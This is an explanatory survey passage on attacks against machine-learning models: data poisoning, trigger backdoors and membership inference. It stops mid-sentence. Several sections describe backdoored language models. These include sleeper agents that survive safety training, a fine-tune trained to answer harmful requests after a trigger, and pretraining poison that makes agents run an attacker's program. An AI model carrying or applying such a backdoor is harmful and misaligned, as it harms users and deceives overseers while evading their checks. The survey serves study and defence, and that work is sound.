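These training sets are tiny, and the results may not carry over to large ones. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) notes that compromising a deep network with a large training set takes many poison examples, and that optimised examples can lie so far from genuine data that a filter easily detects them. The developer is also likely to notice a large fall in accuracy.

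### Poison with correct labels, aimed at one input

An attacker can make a model misjudge one particular input without changing its overall accuracy. If the attacker controls the labels, they can simply add that input to the training set with the wrong label. In many systems, however, a person or an antivirus program assigns the labels, so researchers study clean-label poisoning, in which every poison example has a label that looks correct.

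Shafahi and colleagues do this with feature collisions. The last layer of an image classifier receives only a list of features, φ(x), that the earlier layers have computed from the image x. The attacker picks a target image t, such as an airplane, and a base image b, such as a frog, and computes the poison image

p = argmin over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The term with φ makes the features of p resemble those of the airplane, and the term with β keeps p's pixels close to the frog's, so a person will label it a frog. During training, the boundary shifts to put p on the frog side, and the unaltered airplane, which has nearly the same features, ends up there too.

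The attack works best when the developer reuses a pre-trained network and retrains only its last layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that told dogs from fish, retraining it on 1,800 clean images and one poison image. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. The network's accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5 per cent. The perfect success rate is partly due to the set-up, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, and so could fit every image, including the poison.

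A single poison image failed when every layer was trainable. The earlier layers changed until the poison frog's features resembled those of other frogs again, while the target airplane's features did not change. To prevent this, the researchers used 50 poison images made from different base images and blended a copy of the target into each at 30 per cent opacity. About 60 per cent of these attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. Attacks meant to make it classify an airplane as a frog succeeded 53 per cent of the time for randomly chosen airplanes and 70 per cent of the time for those the network was least sure about.

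Feature collision requires the attacker to know how the victim's network computes its features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes the method as reliable in this white-box setting, but a poison image that collides with the target in one network may not do so in another. Later methods need less knowledge. One of them, Witches' Brew, chooses poison whose effect on the training gradient matches the effect of the error the attacker wants. Jagielski and colleagues used it with 500 poison images to target 30 images at once. It caused errors on 7.2 per cent of the targets when they were chosen at random and 13.4 per cent when they resembled one another.

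### Attacks on a subgroup

That difference suggests that groups of similar inputs make easier targets. Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that causes errors on such a group, rather than on a single input or across all inputs. The attacker collects data similar to the victim's, trains a surrogate network on it, and clusters the examples by the network's internal features. The attacker then adds examples from a chosen cluster to the training set with a wrong label. Unlike an attack on one chosen image, this also affects members of the group that the attacker has never seen.

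On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, the researchers added about one poison image for each training image in the chosen cluster, or roughly 180 in a training set of 25,000. Accuracy on the five worst-hit of 100 clusters fell by an average of 62 percentage points, while accuracy on all other images fell by 1.3. When the attacker's surrogate model had a different architecture from the victim's network, accuracy on the chosen clusters fell by only about 16 points. A text classifier of film reviews was also more resistant, losing 13 points on its five worst-hit clusters.

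The attacker can also choose which group to target by its known characteristics. Jagielski and colleagues poisoned a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent. A developer who checks only average accuracy could easily miss this drop.

Poisoning of a language model can target a task, much as other poisoning targets a subgroup. *PoisonForge* (2026) tests poisoning the examples that teach a model to follow instructions, to make the model mention a chosen entity whenever it performs one kind of task. On average, the poisoned models mentioned the entity in only 0.47 per cent of their responses to other tasks. Across models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with size.

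### Malicious updates in federated learning

Federated learning lets an attacker influence a model's parameters more directly. Many devices, such as phones, each train a copy of a shared model on their own data. They send the resulting parameter changes to a server, which averages them and updates the shared model. The training data stays on the devices, so the server can't inspect it.

A malicious participant can train on poisoned data, or skip training and send an arbitrary update. Suppose ten phones send changes to one parameter. Nine send +1 and the attacker's phone sends −19. The average is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, so one phone in ten has reversed the direction of the update. With a plain average, an attacker who can guess the other updates can set the result to any value. The attacker may want to make the model useless or to cause a narrow error. Jagielski and colleagues cite an attack by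 Bagdasaryan and colleagues that made a federated model misclassify a hand-picked set of green cars.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a statistic that extreme values affect less. The median of the ten updates above is +1, and so is the mean after the server discards the highest and lowest values. Limiting the size of each update also helps.

These methods are weaker against several attackers who send plausible values. Suppose six honest phones send 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 and 2, which have a median of 1. If four attackers all send 0, the median of the ten updates falls to 0.25. An honest phone also sent 0, so the server can't identify the attackers by their values alone. A stricter rule would discard more honest updates, especially those from people whose data is unusual, such as speakers of a minority language. Some systems encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their sum.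 This protects users' privacy but prevents the server from computing a median or checking individual updates.

### Poison on the open web

Large models train on web pages that anyone can create and many people can edit. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could poison such data. Many image datasets consist only of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain name in the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues found that, for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images.

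To test whether a small amount of poisoned data could control a model's output, researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent, in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. In 60 per cent of attempts, the model assigned a chosen image to the class they wanted. They also bought some expired domains that had hosted dataset images and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have corrupted, though they served no poisoned data. They found no signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack.

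Wikipedia has a different weakness. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but many training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, which copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if an editor reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as limits on how fast one person can edit. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2 per cent.

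Poisoned training data could lead language models to give false medical advice. In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues published a study simulating an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful output. Common benchmarks for medical models did not detect the poisoning. The researchers also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of medical relationships, and it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content.

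Poison that reaches the web may still not reach a model, because developers discard most of what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments posted under web pages. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled. When they inserted poison in place of those comments, 71.9 per cent of it survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the remainder passed the filters for language and quality:

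0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At a success rate of about one page in 750, an attacker would have to try about 750,000 pages to get 1,000 of them into the training data, which is feasible with automated commenting. Programmatic advertisements did not work because scripts load them after the page, so their text never appeared in the plain text the researchers extracted. The rate comes from a simulation with one developer's filters and may be too high, since some sites would block automated comments.

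Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, for example Citroen over Renault. When 0.1 per cent of the training text was poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters gave the higher probability to the favoured company's version of a statement 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After both models were fine-tuned on clean conversations, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. Fine-tuning thus removed most of the effect, at least for this kind of bias in a language model this small.

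### Does clean data dilute poison?

A common reason to doubt the threat is that clean data should outweigh a small amount of poison. In the classifier with two means, if each class had 10,000 clean examples instead of 100, the same ten points at 50 would move the boundary only from 5 to about 5.02. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks also tolerate large numbers of random labelling errors.

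Random errors in training data partly cancel out, but an attacker can make every poisoned example shift the model in the same direction. The attacker can also target a part of the data where clean examples are scarce. The other 400 million images in LAION-400M did little to counter 1,000 poisoned images because few of them were relevant to the targeted image. For backdoors, the number of poisoned documents needed seems to stay nearly constant as the dataset grows.

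A larger dataset may also contain more poison. A developer who collects ten times as many web pages will collect about ten times as many poisoned comments if such comments are equally common on the new pages. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, larger models trained on proportionally more text. With poison at 0.001 per cent of that text, the bias before fine-tuning rose from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The largest model had trained on more poison in total, so the percentage of poison alone does not predict the effect. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes over the course of training.

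Deliberate dilution can still work as a defence, as the effect of clean fine-tuning shows. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that can survive defences applied to the data itself, but reports that mixing in clean data can weaken the attack. The developer needs enough data known to be clean, however, which a web-scale dataset can't guarantee.

### Filters and provenance checks

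Filtering relies on poison looking different from ordinary data. In the example with two means, a filter that discards every class A example above 15 would remove the ten points at 50. An attacker who knows the rule can still move the boundary as far by placing poison at 15, but needs 44 examples rather than ten.

Other filters test how an example affects the model. One early method removes any example that lowers accuracy when added to the training set, but it misses clean-label poison, which hardly affects overall accuracy. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) instead compares each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space. A poisoned frog image stands out because its neighbours are airplanes, unless the attacker has planted enough poisoned frogs to outnumber the nearby airplanes.

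Subgroup attacks are hard to filter because the poison consists of ordinary examples with wrong labels, concentrated in one region. Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM, which repeatedly trains a model and removes the examples with the highest loss. TRIM eliminated a 48-point drop in accuracy for one group of faces, but for another group the drop was 26 points with TRIM and 24 without it. In a further test, a filter that clusters examples by their internal features found all the poison. It also discarded a quarter of the data, and the group's drop in accuracy shrank only from 22.2 to 18.8 points.

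They also proved that a learner can't resist these attacks if it decides each subgroup's label from that subgroup's examples alone. An attacker who adds more poisoned examples to a subgroup than it has clean ones can control its label, and the data doesn't reveal which labels are true. The proof doesn't cover defences that use human judgement. A developer could check the model against carefully labelled examples from each subgroup, but would have to know which subgroups to check.

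Developers can also change how the model trains, for example by splitting the data into separate parts, training a model on each, and combining their predictions by vote. Each poison example can then affect only one vote. If 70 of 100 models vote for one class and 30 for another, the attacker has to change at least 20 votes to force a tie, which takes at least 20 poison examples in different parts. However, each model learns from only a hundredth of the data, so accuracy may suffer.

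Provenance checks verify where data came from and whether it has changed. A dataset's publisher can include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The publishers of six datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted this defence, which stops attacks through expired domains. But it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original files in 2023. A hash also offers no protection if the image was already poisoned when the publisher recorded the hash.

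For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest delaying each snapshot so that it can include editors' corrections. Extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent, but edits that look reasonable to a human could still get through. The wider web has neither a trusted original copy nor editors who review every change. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments or filtering them separately from the rest of the page, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. These measures would also remove some useful text, and they don't address poison that attackers publish on their own sites.

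## Backdoors set off by a trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker makes the model associate a trigger with a chosen output during training. At inference, the model produces that output when an input contains the trigger. Poisoning without a trigger needs only the training step, but it changes how the model handles ordinary inputs, whereas a backdoor leaves that behavior almost unchanged.

A spam filter blocks any message whose word weights add up to more than zero. "Pills" has a weight of +3 and "offer" +1. The word "quincunx" almost never appears in email, so its weight is 0. A spammer gets some spam containing "quincunx" into the training set with the label "legitimate". Only that word distinguishes these messages from other spam, so the training algorithm gives it a large negative weight, say −10. The filter still blocks a message with "pills" and "offer", which scores about 4, but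 adding "quincunx" lowers the score to about −6 and lets the message through.

### What the attacker optimises

An attacker who runs the training can build both requirements into the loss. Let T(x) be the input x with the trigger added, and t the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the parameters that minimise

Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ ℓ(f(T(x)), t)

The first sum is the ordinary training loss on clean examples. The second is the loss on triggered examples, which is low when the model outputs t. The number λ is the weight on the second sum. An attacker who can only add training data cannot set λ, but each poisoned example adds a term to the second sum, so adding more of them has much the same effect as raising λ.

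Two numbers describe the result, clean accuracy and the attack success rate. To measure the second, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, take test inputs from every class except t, add the trigger, and count how many the model assigns to t:

Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

They leave out inputs that really belong to t because the model would probably give that answer anyway.

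A working backdoor needs both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. In a test with ten equally common classes, a model that always answers t has an attack success rate of 100 per cent, but its clean accuracy is 10 per cent, so nobody would deploy it. A model without a backdoor has high clean accuracy but an attack success rate near zero.

### BadNets

Research on backdoors in modern neural networks largely begins with *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), although *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with hiding a trojan in a network's weights in 2013. *BadNets* considers a user who pays someone else to train a network. The user chooses the architecture and accepts the trained network if it is accurate enough on held-out examples. Ideally, the attacker would add a second network to detect the trigger, but the user would notice the change in architecture. The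 experiments therefore tested whether a single network with the chosen architecture could both perform the user's task and detect the trigger.

The first experiment used the handwritten digits of MNIST. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. Gu and colleagues copied some training images, added the pixel, changed the labels and trained a standard network on the enlarged set. In one version, the pixel was meant to make the network classify one particular digit as another, and they tried all 90 combinations. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09 per cent of triggered images, and the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the trigger was meant to make the network classify every digit as the next one, so that a 3 became a 4. That network misclassified 0.48 per cent of clean images,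 slightly fewer than the 0.50 per cent for a network trained without the backdoor, and gave the label the attacker wanted on more than 99 per cent of triggered images.

The second experiment used a detector trained on 8,612 images from a US road-sign dataset, with three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, meant to make the detector classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

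| Sticker used as trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs (%) | Stop signs with the sticker classified as speed limits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0 | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 93.7 |

With the bomb sticker as trigger, accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, a larger drop than in the average across classes. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed it. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the stop sign a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

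The last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when someone adapts a downloaded network to a new task. The user retrained the last three layers of the US network on clean images of Swedish signs and left the earlier layers unchanged. Adding the trigger to the Swedish signs lowered the backdoored network's accuracy from 74.9 to 61.6 per cent, a drop of 13.3 points. In a network without the backdoor, adapted the same way, accuracy fell from 72.7 to 70.2 per cent, a drop of 2.5 points. Some neurons in the backdoored network's earlier layers still responded only to the trigger, because the retraining had not changed those layers.

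Gu and colleagues then multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 20 before handing over the US network. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1 per cent, about 25 points below that of a network without the backdoor, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3 per cent. The 25 per cent drop in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version. In both versions, the surviving effect was a general loss of accuracy, which is less useful to an attacker than a chosen wrong answer.

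### Four ways in

The attacker can plant the association through mislabelled data, correctly labelled data, the model's weights or the training code.

An attacker who uses mislabelled data must control some training examples and their labels, but needs no access to the model. Turner and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10's small photographs and found that 75 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000 were enough to plant a backdoor. But such images are conspicuous. The team trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned images, starting with those whose labels fitted worst. A person checking the first 300 images would find about 20 of the poisoned ones, many of them plainly mislabelled.

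In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker controls the images but not the labels. An attacker who wants triggered images classified as birds can therefore add the trigger only to images of real birds. Adding the trigger alone is not enough. When Turner and colleagues added it to a quarter of the images in the chosen class, the attack success rate exceeded 50 per cent for only one of the ten classes. The network could already recognise birds by their appearance, so it could fit the training labels without learning the trigger.

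They solved this by making the birds harder for a model to recognise. Before adding the trigger, they altered each image with projected gradient descent, the method used in evasion attacks, using a separate network they had trained. The images still looked like birds to people, but the trigger became the easiest clue to the label. With 75 of these images, the success rate exceeded 50 per cent for half of the classes, and clean accuracy did not visibly change.

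Developers often crop and flip training images at random, which can remove a trigger placed in one corner. Turner and colleagues therefore put the trigger in all four corners, and the same random changes then made the attack stronger. They could also use a faint trigger in training and a bold one at inference. Wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20 per cent of the time, the bold one worked almost always.

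Clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often than attacks that use wrong labels, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Many also require the attacker to know the whole training set. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that requires only typical examples of the target class and poisons 0.05 per cent of the training data.

An attacker who publishes a model needs no access to the victim's data or training. They can fine-tune a good open model on triggered examples, or set some of the weights directly, as Gu and colleagues did to strengthen their backdoor. They must control the file that victims download and persuade people to use it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that training is so expensive that many people reuse shared models, so one compromised model can affect everyone who reuses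 it. Malware hidden in a model file is a different attack, because it is code that runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners are the first defence against such code, as Microsoft explains in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), but a backdoor is a behaviour the model has learned, and the file contains only ordinary weights.

NIST lists the ability to alter the training code as one of an attacker's capabilities. An attacker who has it can plant a backdoor without controlling the stored dataset or the finished weights. Malicious code could add the trigger to a few images and switch their labels while loading the data, or it could add the second sum of the objective to the loss. The dataset on disk would stay clean, so a developer who inspected only the data would not find the attack.

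### The near-constant number of poisoned documents

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data needed to attack a language model as a share of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed share would mean that attacking a larger model takes more poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models do take more.

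The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

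Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text had noticeably deteriorated.

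The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. These documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor was about as strong in the larger model, even though the share was more than 20 times smaller. It also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

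Clean data probably dilutes the attack so little because almost none of it contains the trigger, just as almost none of it is relevant to poison aimed at a single image. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

They found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1 and 5 per cent, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The model needed more poisoned examples when they came close together, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate parameter updates on poisoned data.

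Next, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the fine-tuning dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. At each of three dataset sizes between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80 per cent with 50 to 90 poisoned examples.

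Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Gibberish is probably among the easiest outputs to teach, since almost any random tokens will do. More complex behaviour, such as harmful actions that depend on the context, may take more documents. That number might also grow with the size of the dataset, a question Souly and colleagues leave open. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the safety training that commercial models later receive.

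### Persistence through later training

In a simplified test, they took models that switched to German after the trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. The test favours the defender, though, because the new examples counteract exactly the behaviour the attacker planted, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to train against. More pre-training on ordinary clean text also weakened the backdoor in Pythia, but only slowly.

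Other backdoors have proved harder to remove. In a 2024 study cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models, which they called sleeper agents. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Souly and colleagues note that these backdoors persisted more often in larger models, but that Hubinger's team planted them after pre-training.

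Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the full sequence. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

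In one version, the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name. The attacker would not have to supply this trigger, because it could appear in an ordinary request from someone at that company. On 92.7 per cent of test requests, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. For the two smaller models, the figures were 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. When the trigger was a rare string of characters inside a document, the largest model's rate was only 10.5 per cent. These rates would be lower for a single attempt.

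At 0.1 per cent, the poison also came to about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues repeated the rare-string attack on the largest model with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the success rate fell to 1.4 per cent, from 20 per cent in the matching run with the full amount. Each figure comes from a single training run, so both are rough, but they suggest that implanting a harmful action that survives later training takes much more poison than implanting gibberish.

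### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Developers normally test a model on held-out examples that resemble the training data. If none of them contains the trigger, the test measures only clean accuracy, which the attacker has kept high by including the first sum in the objective. Testing on more examples of the same kind would not reveal the backdoor. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean one.

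A test set from the same poisoned source might contain the trigger by accident. But if the attacker also mislabelled those examples, the backdoored answer would match the wrong label and count as correct.

Testing a language model with every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences, and the tester would also have to recognise the harmful behaviour when it appeared. Testers therefore need other signs of a backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that check a model before deployment from those that check individual inputs or outputs during use.

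### Reconstructing the trigger

If a classifier has few classes, a defender can search, for each class, for the smallest pattern that pushes almost any input into that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern may be a trigger. This search is far too slow for language models because their vocabularies are so large.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrow the search for a trigger by getting the model to output its training data. Their scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples this way, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and tries them in front of ordinary questions.

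A real trigger tends to leave three signs. The model processes it almost separately from the question, and the model's output becomes more predictable and differs from what it would have produced without the trigger. The scanner keeps the ten strings that best match these signs and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code after the trigger. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

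None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but with such a small sample, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. Even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms for someone screening thousands of public models.

The method mainly suits triggers that are fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, however the user phrases it. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, so there was almost no leaked text to work with. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input rather than particular words. The scanner BAIT, which looks for suspicious outputs instead of triggers, failed to detect it.

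### Inspecting activations and weights

A model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes an input, can show that a backdoor is active even if nobody knows the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests on sleeper agents in which simple classifiers used the activations to predict when the model was about to misbehave, ranking a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time. However, researchers had built those backdoors for the experiment, and a backdoor planted in another way may affect the activations differently.

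*LLM Forensics* (2026) breaks activations down further into separate features, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the backdoor behaviour. Switching off certain other features suppressed it. A defender who can reliably detect triggered prompts may therefore still not know how to disable the backdoor.

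Activation checks can also run while a model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) applies one to adapters, small sets of extra weights that people share to customise a language model. It rejects prompts that cause unusual spikes in the adapter's activations, and it outperformed other input filters in a test with 12,475 triggered prompts and an equal number of clean ones.

Scanning only the weights takes less compute, since the defender does not have to run the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a statistic that ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models in the test, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are very small by current standards. An attacker who knew which layers the scan examined could defeat it by leaving them out of the fine-tuning and filling them with random noise. The scan then identified none of 16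 backdoors, and the attack still worked every time in the eight models with noise in those layers.

An agent's developer can also defend against a backdoor without finding it, because the agent must eventually attempt the harmful action, whatever the trigger is. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent may do, running its commands in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures offer little protection when the harm comes from the answer itself, such as a wrong label for a road sign.

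## Privacy attacks on training data and on the model

Membership inference and training-data extraction harm the people whose data was used for training, while model extraction harms the model's owner, who paid for the data and the training. The owner has an obvious reason to prevent copying of the model, but perhaps a weaker one to prevent leaks about other people, who may never find out.

The fact that a record was in the training data can itself be sensitive. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that calculates drug doses for people with a certain disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was used to train the model may also learn that the patient has the disease.

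### Why models leak

Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a model usually fits them better than it fits new ones. This gap is called overfitting, and accuracy figures can hide how large it is. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It correctly classified 99.9 per cent of its training images and 93.6 per cent of new ones, but its average loss was 71 times as high on new images (0.2272) as on training images (0.0032). The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct class, so these averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 80 per cent for new images and 99.7 per cent for training images.

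A network can also memorise individual examples. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which standard networks learned datasets with completely random labels. There was no rule to find, so the networks must have stored the labels one by one. Some memorisation may be necessary for the best accuracy. If a training set contains a single photograph of an unusual breed of dog, a model may have to remember that photograph to recognise the breed later.

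An attacker can see more of this when a service returns probabilities instead of only a label. For example, a model might assign "dog" a probability of 99.7 per cent for a training photograph and 80 per cent for a new one, but a service that returns only the label would give the same answer for both.

### From shadow models to a likelihood ratio

The simplest form of membership inference flags a record as part of the training set if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. But any good classifier has a low loss on an easy record, such as a clear photograph of a red car, whether or not the record was in its training set. The attacker therefore needs to know how low the loss on that kind of record would be if the model hadn't been trained on it.

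Shokri and colleagues addressed this with shadow models, surrogate models whose training data the attacker chooses. The attacker trains several of them on data similar to the target's, then queries each one with records it trained on and records it did not. The attacker labels the resulting probabilities "in" or "out" and trains a classifier for each of the target's output classes to tell the two apart. The classifier for a record's class then uses the target model's output to predict whether that record was in the target's training data.

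The researchers tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. Neither company disclosed what kind of model it used. The attack had a median accuracy of 94 per cent against Google's models and 74 per cent against Amazon's, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It still reached 90 per cent against Google's when they trained the shadow models entirely on synthetic data. Its accuracy was over 70 per cent on hospital discharge records from Texas.

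That method treats all records in a class alike, although some are much easier than others. Carlini and colleagues instead compare each record with itself. In their likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, half of the shadow models train on the record in question and half do not. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the probability p of the correct class and converts it to

φ = log(p / (1 − p))

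This conversion stretches out the values near 0 and 1, so that the results roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of φ for the models that trained on the record ("in") and for those that did not ("out"). Finally, the attacker queries the target model, computes its φ and divides the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

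N is the normal density, the formula for a bell curve. If Λ exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker declares the record a member of the training set.

Suppose the target gives the correct class of an unusual image a probability of 99.6 per cent, which makes φ about 5.5. Shadow models trained on the image have an average φ of 6, those trained without it have an average of 3, and both groups have a variance of 1. Then Λ = e^(−0.125) / e^(−3.125) = e³, or about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy image, the averages might be 6 and 5.8, and the same probability of 99.6 per cent would give a Λ of about 0.92, which is no evidence of membership. An attack based only on the loss would treat the two images identically.

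LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding that ratio detects the most true cases of any test with the same false-alarm rate. LiRA only approximates this test, since it reduces each model to one number and assumes those numbers follow a bell curve.

The attack takes a lot of computing because it needs many shadow models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for most datasets. For CIFAR-10, each model takes six minutes to train, so 256 take about a day, and the attacker can use the same models for every image in the dataset. A version that needs less computing trains only "out" models, which the attacker can prepare before choosing a target record. It found at most 20 per cent fewer members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), LiRA is still the main benchmark for newer methods.

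### Counting false accusations

Researchers used to judge membership inference by its accuracy on a set with equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues show why this is misleading with two hypothetical attacks. One determines membership with certainty for 0.1 per cent of users and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05 per cent of the time for any user. Both are 50.05 per cent accurate, but only the first reveals anything useful about individual users.

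The loss-threshold attack is unreliable at identifying images that were in the training data (members). It reached about 60 per cent accuracy on a CIFAR-10 classifier by recognising non-members from their high loss. Among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident, only 48 per cent were members.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags, and reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members it finds. Measured this way, the order of the attacks changes:

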